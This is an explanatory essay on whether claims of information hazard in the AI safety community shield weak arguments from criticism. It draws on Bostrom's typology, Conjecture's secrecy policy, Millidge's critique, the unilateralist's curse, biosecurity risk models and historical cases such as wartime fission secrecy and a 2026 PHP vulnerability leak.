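# Whether infohazard caution in the AI safety community has become a shield against criticism

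## What is an information hazard, and what is the complaint about it?

An information hazard, or infohazard, is a risk of harm that arises from spreading true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2011. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, use it for ideas they think are too dangerous to publish. The typical case is a capabilities insight, an idea that helps people build more powerful AI rather than safer AI. A researcher who comes across one may keep quiet about it and tell colleagues, donors or critics that it is too dangerous to share.

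Critics, many of them inside the field, have come to distrust danger as a reason for withholding information. They say it also protects weak arguments, raises the standing of the people who invoke it, and shuts out anyone who might test their claims. Defenders reply that some information really is dangerous, and that no one could keep secrets if they had to explain each one in full.

### Bostrom's definition

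Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may "cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition excludes lies and mistakes but is still broad, and Bostrom sorted the hazards into about thirty types.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. The idea that nuclear fission could drive a bomb may be all that a capable developer needs, and proof that somebody has already done it makes a second attempt more likely. An attention hazard can arise even when the facts are already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and defenders who talk constantly about viral attacks help narrow the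 search. Bostrom added that clumsy suppression can also draw attention to an idea, because an adversary who notices the concealment will guess that the idea is valuable.

Other types harm only the person who learns the information. Bostrom illustrates the spoiler hazard with his father, who would avoid the news all day so that he could watch a recorded football match in suspense, and his grandfather, who had seen it live and could never resist dropping hints. Some other hazards on the list attract less sympathy. An intellectual property hazard is the risk that a rival firm obtains a company's know-how, and an embarrassment hazard is the risk that disclosing an awkward fact damages somebody's reputation. Taken literally, the definition implies that a laboratory that hides a failed project is responding to an information hazard.

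Calling information a hazard therefore does little to settle what to do about it. Bostrom declined to weigh the harms of information against its benefits, and wrote that in many cases the best response to a hazard is to carry on as though it did not exist. Convergence Analysis, a research group, wrote in an explainer that a piece of information is an information hazard if someone has a specific reason to expect harm from it, even if the harm never comes. If they merely think it wise to bear the possibility in mind, the group suggested calling it a "potential" information hazard. It also advised against applying the label to a whole field such as biology. A specific reason to expect harm amounts to a threat model, which is a concrete account of how the harm would come about, including who would cause it and by what steps.

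### Who is involved

Several organisations and websites recur in the dispute. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, is a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. It worked for many years on alignment, the problem of giving smarter-than-human AI the values people want it to have, and for part of that time it kept its results internal by default. Conjecture is an AI company that published its own secrecy rules in July 2022. LessWrong, an online forum for people who want to improve their reasoning and decisions, grew out of Yudkowsky's blog posts. The Effective Altruism Forum, which opened in 2014, is a similar forum for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Coefficient Giving (2025), a grantmaker that has funded AI safety since 2015, was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

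### The dispute over the word

In July 2022 Yudkowsky argued that the term was far too broad and that "infohazard" should mean only information that a person would rather not hear for their own sake, such as a spoiler. He would exclude a cheap way to make nuclear weapons from household materials, because the average person would come to no harm by knowing it and might even profit by selling it, although society as a whole would much prefer that nobody knew. The personal sense had given the word strange, half-mystical overtones, and he did not want people to associate them with secrets that are dangerous in an ordinary way. He preferred "sociohazard", and later "exfohazard", for information like the weapons recipe. He thought "secret" was already the English word for information that one party hides because it would help somebody else at that party's expense.

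People who disagreed replied that Bostrom's paper had fixed the meaning a decade earlier, that biodefence specialists used the word in his sense, and that collectively dangerous information comes up in serious work much more often than information that harms the person who knows it. Later usage has mostly followed Bostrom's. Two weeks after Yudkowsky's objection, Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) described the word as underspecified, gave both senses, and adopted it for information that speeds up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. A minority still use "exfohazard", as in the 2025 explainer *Can Knowledge Hurt You?*

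The dispute over the two senses matters because the listener has different rights under each. An adult can accept the risk of being distressed by a fact and ask to hear it anyway. But if the danger is that the fact would spread and someone would misuse it, the listener's consent doesn't remove the danger, and refusing to tell them implies some doubt about whether they can keep a secret. A speaker who says only "that's an infohazard" leaves it unclear whether they are protecting the listener or excluding them.

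### Other reasons for silence

A hazard claim, as used here, is a statement that the speaker is withholding something because sharing it would be dangerous. Organisations withhold information for many other reasons, and one way to tell them apart is to ask who would be harmed if the information got out. Leaking a trade secret would harm the firm, which would lose an advantage over its competitors. Leaking a personnel matter would harm an employee or somebody who spoke in confidence. Disclosing a failed project may harm only the people whose reputation depends on it. Sometimes disclosure would harm no one, and the work stays unpublished because nobody has had the weeks needed to write it up.

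Several of these reasons are respectable. Bostrom counted trade secrets and the anonymity of clients and reviewers among the exceptions to openness that most people accept. He also cited a study which found that publishing detailed transcripts of the US Federal Reserve's monetary policy committee meetings stifled dissent in them. But a warning about public catastrophe is harder to challenge than any of these reasons. A critic can respond to "we haven't had time" by asking for a rough draft, but after hearing "it would be dangerous" has to either drop the question or seem reckless.

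The term "information hazard" is broad enough to make it easy to slide from one reason for secrecy to another. Bostrom's typology includes embarrassment, and *Can Knowledge Hurt You?* puts corporate trade secrets in the same class as military plans. Conjecture saw the problem and wrote into its policy that the rules covered "infohazards, not PR hazards, reputational hazards, etc." That is a good rule, but it can't separate motives that coincide. For a company that trains neural networks, a technique that trains them faster is both a capabilities insight and a commercial asset, and an outsider can't tell from the company's silence which of the two was the reason for it.

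### What a refusal can cover

Even a valid claim that information is hazardous justifies withholding less than it may seem to. Someone who refuses to explain can be withholding four separate things: the dangerous detail, the argument that rests on it, the estimate the argument produces, and how their earlier claims turned out.

Ines, an invented researcher, runs a small safety institute. She has found a trick she believes makes it ten times cheaper to train a large AI model. She tells her donors that AI able to do most office work will probably arrive within four years, down from her earlier estimate of fifteen, and that her reasons are too hazardous to share. If the trick works and publishing it would speed up a race she fears, she has good reason not to reveal how it works.

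Ines could still share her argument by writing that an undisclosed method cuts training costs tenfold and that cheaper training brings the date forward. A critic could then check whether the saving is large enough to explain her forecast. If the computing power behind the largest models grows fourfold a year anyway (an illustrative figure), a tenfold saving equals log 10 ÷ log 4, or about 1.7 years of ordinary growth. That cannot by itself explain a forecast that moved by eleven years. Either Ines has further reasons or she has made a mistake, and her donors could find that out without learning the secret.

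The estimate is a date and a probability, which nobody can use to train a model. Her record wouldn't reveal the trick either. If Ines has announced five breakthroughs before, she could say how many worked when tried at full scale and how many had already been published. Partial disclosure means releasing this kind of material while withholding the dangerous part.

Hazards can attach to these other items too. News that a tenfold saving exists is an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense, since it tells competitors that the search is worthwhile. Conjecture applied this idea broadly. Its policy gave five examples of presumptive infohazards. Three were code, a technique and a theory for training networks faster. The other two were letting outsiders know that the company used a speed-up already in the literature, or that it was interested in using one. Conjecture classed these two as dangerous because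 of the attention they would draw. It also preferred that people with no need to know should not learn how many secret projects there were, which would hide part of the record too. Competitors may have watched the company closely enough to warrant all this, but that is a separate threat model, and showing that a technique is hazardous does not justify it.

### Three versions of the complaint

The mildest version of the complaint is that secrecy limits feedback, because outsiders can't correct an idea they haven't seen, however honest its owner is. Hardly anyone disputes this. Conjecture conceded in its own policy that asking many people about one's work "helps a lot" and that nearly all ideas are useful mainly as input to other people's thinking. But one can accept this and still think secrecy is worth the lost feedback. Conjecture calculated that if each of thirty people has a 95 per cent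 chance of keeping all its secrets, there is only a 21 per cent chance that all thirty will, so it restricted secrets even among its own staff. On that reasoning, refusing to tell a trusted colleague a secret is not a sign of bad faith.

A stronger version of the complaint is that secrecy rewards the people who claim it. Someone who hints at a dangerous idea suggests that they were clever enough to have it and responsible enough to keep it secret, and nobody else can check. If so, there will be too many hazard claims, even though any single one may be true and sincere. Bostrom came close to saying this. He warned that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on national-security insiders, in whose culture "access to deeper secrets conveys higher status". Kantrowitz was writing about classified military work, so the quotation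 offers a plausible mechanism but no evidence that it operates in AI safety. Under Conjecture's rules, staff could generally tell others that they were on a secret project but nothing more, which allows them to gain status without scrutiny. However, the same rules discouraged them from volunteering that they were keeping a secret at all.

The harshest version of the complaint is that people use hazard claims to avoid criticism. Protective secrecy is withholding information in a way that spares the holder from criticism, whether or not the holder intends or notices this. Caution is genuine when the expected harm of disclosure explains the withholding, which would end if the harm were absent. A researcher may sincerely fear a leak and also, without quite noticing, fear it most when a sceptic asks for the argument. That makes the accusation hard to prove and just as hard to rebut. To support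 it, a critic needs particular episodes in which a refusal to disclose deflected a criticism, and some sign that danger does not explain the refusal. Beren Millidge, a critic with experience inside the alignment community, makes all three complaints in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023), while accepting that true infohazards exist.

The claim that caution *has become* a shield also implies a change over time, and the evidence for a trend is thin. LessWrong's *Information Hazards* topic page lists 58 posts: nine from before 2020, 13 from 2020, two from 2021, 13 each from 2022 and 2023, and four each from 2024 and 2025. A post about hazards doesn't necessarily claim that some piece of information is hazardous (one of the 58 concerns video games), so the count tracks interest in the subject and is little evidence of how often people invoked hazards to avoid a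 question. That interest has fallen since 2023. Meanwhile, MIRI shifted much of its effort in 2023 to explaining the risk of extinction from AI to a broad audience, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published a book on the subject, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If caution did become a shield, the most likely period is the years up to 2023.

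## When do real hazards justify silence?

The argument for withholding information is strongest in biology, where a single published design could help a small group kill a great many people and cannot be taken back. Bakerlee and Alexanian wrote *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* for newcomers to the field, and the May 2024 version is for an introductory course run by the training organisation BlueDot Impact. They illustrate the argument with a numerical example. They call it contrived, but it shows what someone has to believe for silence to be worthwhile.

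### What early publication costs

Suppose a new bioweapon design accounts for 5 per cent of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next thirty years. If everyone who has thought of it keeps quiet, other people will find it in ten years, and the world will face it for the remaining twenty. If someone publishes it today, the world will face it for all thirty years, which is 50 per cent longer. Bakerlee and Alexanian assume that risk grows in proportion to exposure, and conclude that publication could add 2.5 percentage points to the total thirty-year risk.

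That figure doesn't follow from their premises. The 5 per cent is a share of the total risk, so half as much again adds 2.5 per cent of that total. If the total is 10 per cent, the design contributes 0.5 points under silence and 0.75 points under publication, and the total rises from 10 to 10.25 per cent. The increase could reach 2.5 points only if the total risk were 100 per cent, meaning that a catastrophe was certain. (The sum does work if 5 per cent is the design's own probability of causing a catastrophe, but the guidance describes it as a share.)

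The argument still holds after the correction. A quarter of a percentage point is one chance in 400, so if the catastrophe would kill, say, 100 million people, publishing would cause 250,000 deaths in expectation. Very few papers do enough good to justify that.

The rediscovery date matters more than the slip. If other people will find the design in t years, and its share of the risk stays at 5 per cent, publishing now raises the total risk by 5 per cent × t ÷ (30 − t). The model also leaves out any benefit from publication. If publishing prompts defences that nobody would otherwise build, it lowers the total risk when those defences cut the design's yearly danger by more than t ÷ 30.

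| Years until rediscovery | Rise in total risk | A 10 per cent total becomes | Cut in yearly danger needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 per cent | 10.02 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 5 | 1 per cent | 10.1 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 10 | 2.5 per cent | 10.25 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 20 | 10 per cent | 11 per cent | 67 per cent |

The longer an idea would otherwise stay hidden, the greater the defensive benefit needed to justify publishing it. A small benefit is enough if a rival is expected to publish next year, but it would have to be enormous if the idea could stay hidden for two decades. The strength of a hazard claim therefore depends largely on a guess about how soon someone else will find the idea, and the person withholding it can often share that guess without revealing the idea.

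Bakerlee and Alexanian expect that, at least in biology, a hazardous idea kept secret will take a long time to occur to someone else, and that disclosing it will bring little benefit. Darwin had the idea of natural selection about twenty years before Wallace did, so even an idea that looks obvious in hindsight can take a long time to occur to a second person. Disclosure may also help less than it does in software, because engineers can usually patch a software flaw, but a weakness in the human immune system may have no fix. The most useful defences, such as cleaner indoor air and better protective equipment, make sense whichever pathogen appears.

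*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues that when an idea would be rediscovered depends on who is looking for it. A few sophisticated state programmes probably know the easy ideas already, or soon will, so publishing those ideas mostly helps defenders. A large number of unskilled attackers might never get past even an easy step without help. Anyone who claims that attackers would have found an idea anyway therefore has to specify which attackers they mean.

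### The unilateralist's curse

Even a researcher who has weighed all this carefully has a reason not to act on their own judgement. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical group of people who all want what is best for everyone, any one of whom can act alone. Each estimates whether publishing would do good, and each estimate contains some error. The secret gets out if just one person is too optimistic, so the most optimistic member in effect decides for everybody.

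If n people each have a probability p of publishing and decide independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 25 people with a 5 per cent chance each, that is 1 − 0.95^25, or about 72 per cent, so the secret will probably get out even though each person is very likely to stay silent. Bostrom and his co-authors derive p from how harmful publication would be. In their model, if the harm is as large as the typical error in judging it, one person wrongly publishes about 16 per cent of the time, and the odds that at least one person in a group of four does so are roughly even.

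The formula's result depends heavily on the assumption that people make mistakes independently. People in a small field read the same papers and talk to the same friends, so their mistakes overlap. If all 25 would make the same mistake or none of them would, the chance of publication falls to 5 per cent. Most real groups will lie between that case and full independence. The formula also requires a value for n, and someone holding a secret often doesn't know how many other people have had the same thought.

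Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also arises when any one member of a group can block something that requires everyone's consent. A community where a single hazard claim is enough to stop a paper has this problem. If each of 25 colleagues has an independent 5 per cent chance of objecting wrongly, at least one will object to about 72 per cent of harmless papers. The curse is therefore a good reason to consult others and follow the group's judgement, but not a reason to give each person a veto.

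Most of the paper's remedies involve other people. Members of the group can pool their evidence and reasoning. If pooling would spread the hazard, they can defer to an institution or a vote, or each demand stronger evidence before acting. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

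Bostrom and colleagues had doubts about their own principle. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote among the people cleared to read them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further, defending unilateral action and remarking that people tend to cite the curse when they want to stop somebody else. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* makes the more technical objection that a person's choice matters only if nobody else has published, and other people's restraint is some evidence that they saw a danger. Someone who reasons this way will want stronger grounds for publishing than their own first impression, which weakens the curse without any rule. Bostrom and colleagues describe much the same adjustment, but doubt that people can usually carry it out. None of these objections is a reason not to ask a colleague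 before publishing.

### Al-Qaeda's attention

The best-known historical example of an attention hazard comes from al-Qaeda. In a message dated April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, told the group's military chief that they had become aware of biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" about how simple they were to make. Al-Qaeda's programme began a month later. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote the message in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. It came from a computer that a journalist bought in Kabul after the US-led invasion.

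This evidence is unusually direct because the adversary himself credits the warnings, but it is only one man's account. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Wesley (2005), in *Al-Qaeda’s WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan*, describes an earlier attempt to buy uranium in Sudan, in late 1993 or early 1994. At most, then, Western warnings steered a group that already wanted weapons of mass destruction towards biological ones.

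It is also unclear how much damage the steering did. The programme started with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and Pita and Gunaratna report that its first scientist never obtained a lethal strain of anthrax. But Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, says that the group did acquire anthrax strains and that only the invasion stopped the work.

The case is awkward for anyone who wants a rule about technical details. Pita and Gunaratna suggest that the warning al-Zawahiri had in mind may have been a television appearance in November 1997 by William Cohen, then the US defence secretary. Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same quantity of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. He didn't explain how to make anthrax, so keeping laboratory methods secret would not have prevented the warning. Banning such warnings would make it hard for a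 government to explain why the public should pay for defences.

### What the physicists kept back

Physicists tried to keep research on nuclear fission secret twice, in 1939 and 1940, and only the second attempt worked. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart, reconstructs the story from letters and interviews. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that Nazi Germany could build a bomb using a chain reaction, in which neutrons from one splitting uranium nucleus split others. In March 1939 he persuaded Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University to delay its papers on those neutrons, and leading British physicists backed the plan.

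Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to join the secrecy pact. Its members disliked secrecy on principle, doubted that everyone would honour the pact, and worried about losing credit and funding to whoever published first. A misleading American press release also led them to think the main facts were already public. In April *Nature* published their estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries. One dissenting team was enough to defeat the plan, much as the unilateralist's formula suggests. But the team did not decide independently, because it published partly in the belief that others would.

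By the spring of 1940, the war had changed some minds about withholding results. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could be used to slow neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the measurement, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, persuaded him to do so. Later that year, German scientists also measured carbon's absorption, got the wrong result, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of.

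Weart says that publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and that degree of caution seems about right. The German mistake was real, but we can only guess whether an American number would have corrected it and whether a reactor would then have led to a bomb in time. Secrecy also mattered much more for some results than for others. Groups in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union all worked out within months of each other that a reactor was possible in principle, so keeping that secret could only have delayed rivals a little. Keeping the carbon figure secret mattered more because rivals had the wrong answer and did not know it.

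The successful attempt also had a review process. In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of scientists before printing them. The committee circulated the papers for comment, cleared the harmless ones, and sent the rest only to a limited number of researchers, so even the withheld papers had expert readers. Breit expected to publish those papers eventually with their original dates, so that the authors would keep the credit.

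### Has safety research sped up AI?

In AI safety, the usual fear is of leaking an insight that would help people build more capable systems, and this was one of MIRI's reasons for keeping its results internal. Some published safety research has clearly helped people build such systems, but it is hard to say how much sooner they arrived because of it.

The best-documented example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them motivated by safety, published an influential version in 2017. They wanted to teach machines goals that nobody could write down precisely. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same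 method and set off a rush of investment.

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, disputed in early 2023 that this had made much difference to the pace of AI. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and he thought that leaving the method unused would have delayed progress and led to a more abrupt jump later. Christiano was defending his own work, but his first point is hard to dismiss, since companies had strong commercial reasons to make their chatbots helpful.

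A smaller example comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", components that let a language model pick up a pattern earlier in a text and continue it. Later that year, the designers of H3, a possible alternative to the standard architecture for language models, used a test based on induction heads to find what their approach lacked. But they also used an older memory test that exposed a similar weakness, so they might have found the problem without Anthropic's work.

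In the risk model, t is unknown for both examples. If companies would have found human feedback within a year, keeping it secret would have gained little time, and other safety researchers would have lost a tool they now use constantly. If companies would have taken five years, the case for silence looks much stronger. The examples justify checking a safety paper for capabilities insights before publication, but they are weak support for keeping a whole research programme private.

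### The PHP leak

A flaw in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70 per cent of websites, tested the timing of disclosure in October 2026. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that in early August, researchers at the security firm Calif, working with an OpenAI model, found a way to take over machines running PHP. A small group then kept it secret for about ten weeks while preparing a fix that changed around 200 files.

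The secret began to come out on 20 October, a day before the planned release, when a forum post gave the reference numbers of two flaws and the versions they affected, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. Calif then mistakenly published a video of its own working attack. The next morning another company released software that already contained the fix, which a skilled attacker can use to work out the flaw. The PHP team issued its patches that day. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to consider taking offline anything they could not fix at once. London's Metropolitan Police and some Dutch government services took sites down.

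Sundararajan, in *Black October*, cites the chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from attack, as saying that attempted attacks rose from thousands before the leak to millions. The leak did not cause all of that increase. A patch reveals the flaw it repairs, so attempts would have surged after an orderly release as well. The leak added a short period in which attackers had clues and defenders had no patch. Some attackers may have known about the flaw even before the leak. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* says that decoy servers at Amazon recorded attempted attacks about four days before disclosure.

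The damage so far looks smaller than people feared. About three weeks after the patch, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* counted only a handful of confirmed break-ins. It reported that some experts thought the threat was overblown, partly because the attack is harder to carry out on a live site than in a demonstration. Others warned that break-ins often take weeks or months to surface. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been an emergency or an overreaction.

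Ten weeks of silence still seems reasonable, because the group had to write a fix and meant to publish when the fix was ready. Linux distributors received the patches before the public did, so people who could use the information to protect others had it first. Lewis and colleagues similarly recommend that biologists disclose information in whatever way most disadvantages the people likely to misuse it. A much longer silence would have been dangerous, because a second team, at the security company Wiz, had also found the flaws. A capabilities insight has no patch, so its holder has to find some other date or condition for ending the silence.

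### Why secrets still need reviewers

The PHP maintainers had also misjudged the underlying bug earlier. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* reports that a small team had known about it for two years, had not at first thought it serious, and had gone back and forth over how to fix it. The PHP Foundation had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, so a lack of staff could explain this without bad faith. A few more expert readers, sworn to secrecy if necessary, might have noticed the danger sooner.

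Secrecy can also hide an overestimate of the danger. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. A journal let them withhold the genetic sequence so that nobody could use it to make the toxin before a treatment existed. This was responsible given what they knew, but, as Lewis and colleagues explain, it also limited the number of laboratories that could develop a treatment or check the claim. When other laboratories obtained the bacteria, their tests contradicted both the reported sequence and the finding about antitoxins, which had been the main reason for withholding the sequence.

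Bakerlee and Alexanian accept much of this. In their guidance, they agree with the objection that such caution is awful for people's ability to reason together, and they admit that it constrains new thinking and leaves newcomers struggling to work out what is going on. They advise consulting experienced people before acting and, where a specific threat calls for it, telling the few who could develop countermeasures. This gives someone who holds a dangerous detail a reason to choose readers carefully, but not to withhold it from everyone. The rest of the argument can still be open to all. Bakerlee and Alexanian published their risk model in full, so any reader can find the mistake in it, and the model contains nothing that would help anyone build a weapon.

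## How could a hazard claim protect a weak argument?

If Bakerlee and Alexanian had called their risk model too hazardous to share and released only the final figure, the mistake in the model would have gone uncorrected. Beren Millidge, whose 2023 essay makes all three versions of the complaint, thinks secrecy causes AI safety researchers to miss corrections like this. He worked at Conjecture, and says he accepted the case for secrecy when he entered the field but turned against it after seeing secrecy in practice. Most of his explanation assumes that everyone involved is honest.

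### How false claims build up

In the process Millidge describes, a researcher has an idea that might speed up AI and keeps it secret. Colleagues therefore have no chance to spot an obvious flaw or recall a paper that already tested it. The researcher could look for that paper alone, but a proper literature search is gruelling, and there is little reason to do one for an idea they have already decided not to pursue. An experiment would tell them more, because clever ideas in machine learning often fail in practice and some that sounded stupid have worked. But alignment researchers often lack the time or skills to run one, and Millidge says their colleagues tend to look down on such experiments because testing a capabilities insight is itself capabilities research.

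Even a careful literature search can mislead a researcher, because people rarely publish failures. An apparent gap may be a place where several doctoral students tried the obvious approach and gave up. The researcher then concludes that the idea is new and that dangerous ideas are easy to have.

Claiming that an idea is hazardous raises a researcher's standing, and nobody can take that standing away while the idea stays hidden. Millidge compares this to a market in which traders cannot bet against an overpriced share. Since false claims bring a reward and no penalty, he expects people to make too many of them.

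Skipping the usual checks could make hazard claims much less reliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 ideas seem dangerous to researchers and 5 of them really would speed up AI. If a literature search and a quick test rule out nine in ten of the other 95, about 10 of those remain, and roughly a third of the remaining hazard claims are right. Without those checks, only one in twenty is right, even if every claimant is sincere. The desire for status then leads to more claims, from people who half suspect that their idea is worthless or, as Millidge suggests, from people who have no idea to withhold.

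A worthless idea does little damage if its owner keeps it private, but it starts to protect a weak argument when the owner relies on it in public while still withholding it. Millidge says that people can defend a belief, and leaders a decision, by citing hazardous reasons they cannot share, which leaves a questioner with nothing to answer. He adds that a cynical leader could use hazard claims to keep staff from comparing notes or to threaten whistleblowers. He presents this as a danger and gives no examples of it happening.

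Experiments on government secrets give the status step some support. In *The Secrecy Heuristic*, Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) asked people to judge documents that supposedly came from the US State Department and the National Security Council. People rated the documents' quality higher when they were secret than when they were public. In another of the paper's experiments, people gave secret information more weight when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. The researchers wrote in The New York Times that this happened with otherwise identical information. But the participants could see the information, and a government had supposedly classified it. Someone who hears a hazard claim has only the claimant's word, and may well be more sceptical.

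In the survey experiment reported in *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, respondents generally disliked secret talks between governments. They were more accepting when the talks contained sensitive information, and less accepting when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. If people judge secrecy in research the same way, someone who wants to avoid criticism could make secrecy more acceptable by citing a hazard.

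### Ideas that were already in print

Millidge's most direct evidence comes from his own conversations. He says people told him many times that they had thought of something "super infohazardous". When they later told him the idea, he found that they had reinvented one that had been in the machine-learning literature for several years. The evidence that it worked was very mixed, which explained why few people used it and why the person had never heard of it.

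This is one person's testimony. Millidge doesn't identify the ideas or the people, and he doesn't say how many hazard claims he found to be sound, so nobody can work out a failure rate. He could also judge only the ideas that people chose to show him, and they may have held back the most dangerous ones. He could hardly publish a list without breaking confidences, but the secrecy he criticizes makes his account hard to check.

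In a LessWrong thread about the essay *the problem with infohazards as a concept*, a reader asked for specific examples. The only reply was about chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The commenter did not claim inside knowledge, but understood that some people at Conjecture had thought of the technique and judged it hazardous fairly shortly before other researchers published it. This is hearsay, and it fits only part of Millidge's account. Chain-of-thought prompting works very well, so if the story is true, Conjecture's staff were right about its power. Their mistake would have been to expect an idea that the commenter called "obvious to any schoolteacher" to stay secret.

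People in the same thread argued at length about how likely a small group is to hold a dangerous secret. Millidge thinks capabilities research resembles an efficient market, with so many people searching that somebody has probably already tried any simple idea. He compares it, uncharitably by his own account, to a party of socialist intellectuals who all say they have billion-dollar business ideas but are too principled to use them. One commenter replied that whole fields can grow out of a few compact ideas, and that a small group might well find one. Another pointed to Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, the mathematics of sending messages, in the 1940s, apparently with nobody close behind him. Others thought somebody else would soon have made the same discovery.

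The Shannon example shows that such secrets are possible. It is much weaker evidence that a typical hazard claim is true, because in a generation a field can produce one Shannon and hundreds of people who mistakenly think they have had an idea like his.

### When would a hazard claim be acceptable?

Millidge would reserve hazard claims for exceptional cases. He thinks people should make one only when they have strong empirical evidence that:

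- the idea advances capabilities substantially, by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference;
- it works on real machine-learning systems at scale;
- the machine-learning community does not already know about it;
- it is purely about capabilities and has no implications for safety.

Under these conditions, a claimant would have to do the literature search and run the experiment. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience, replied that the conditions might have helped where Millidge worked but would make a poor general rule.

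Byrnes objects mainly to the second condition, and he explains why with an analogy. In a world with modern aircraft but no rockets, the first rockets would perform far worse than the aircraft, and for a long time they would not fly at all, because nobody had invented rocket fuel. Inventing the fuel would be progress towards a rocket but would not improve an aircraft. Byrnes expects that AI powerful enough to transform the world will need a new paradigm, in which case today's systems are the aircraft. He thinks obscure theoretical neuroscientists are doing the most hazardous AI work on Earth, with models that do nothing impressive but each explain a small part of how the brain works.

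If Byrnes is right about the paradigm, an idea can be dangerous years before it works, and Millidge's second condition would let it through. But the rocket fuel analogy also makes false claims harder to catch, because someone with only aircraft to test on could hardly tell rocket fuel from a useless liquid.

Byrnes's own advice limits this problem. If capabilities researchers are likely to find and publish an idea anyway before transformative AI arrives, he suggests that it may make sense for an alignment researcher to keep it private and work on something else until they do. He points out that this is also a good strategy if the idea is wrong, but that holds only if the researcher really does put the idea aside. A researcher who cites the undisclosed idea as support for a forecast or a strategy is asking other people to rely on something that nobody has been able to test.

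Byrnes also thinks the first question should be what exactly a person is thinking of saying, to whom, and in what context, rather than whether the idea is hazardous. Somebody has probably already proposed the next paradigm and been ignored. An unknown person who proposes it again probably does no harm, even if they are right, because people make such claims all the time and nobody listens. A prominent researcher who says the same thing in a NeurIPS keynote might do a great deal of harm, and so might somebody who controls research funding or releases ready-to-run code.

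Prominent people therefore have better reasons for silence than the junior researchers who imitate them. Unfortunately, their unexplained claims also carry the most weight. It also follows that a good reason not to publish an idea does not by itself justify hiding it from one discreet critic. The person withholding it needs a reason specific to that critic, such as that they might leak it.

Millidge's fourth condition looks too strict for a simpler reason. Few people worried about AI would want to see an idea published if it helped capabilities enormously and safety only a little. Another commenter in the thread proposed comparing how many months silence would delay capabilities with how many months the secrecy procedures would delay alignment, and estimated that there are 10 to 100 capabilities researchers for every alignment researcher. A different commenter argued that a community so outnumbered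 needs to keep secrets, because the larger side will make more use of anything the smaller one publishes.

The same ratio limits what secrecy can achieve. If capabilities researchers outnumber alignment researchers ten to one, and both groups have equally good ideas per head, complete silence from alignment researchers would hide one new capabilities idea in eleven. It would also cut alignment researchers off from nearly all of one another's work. Hiding one exceptional insight could justify that loss, but hiding an ordinary one probably could not. Millidge himself would keep quiet about a new technique that made training a hundred times faster.

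### How access becomes rank

Access to secrets also marks status inside an organisation. Millidge observed that senior staff see more hazardous material than junior staff and usually decide what counts as hazardous. He also noted that an invitation to a secret project shows that your bosses trust you. He expects the ability to judge hazards to rise with seniority to some extent, but says that status usually matters more in practice.

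Conjecture set up such a system in a policy it published in 2022. The company gave accountability as its first reason for publishing the policy, and wrote "shame on us if we break this principle". The policy divided projects into secret (known only to listed individuals), private (known to particular groups) and public. An "appointed infohazard coordinator" had access to every secret and private project. The coordinator was the chief executive, Connor Leahy, who led the company until 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*.

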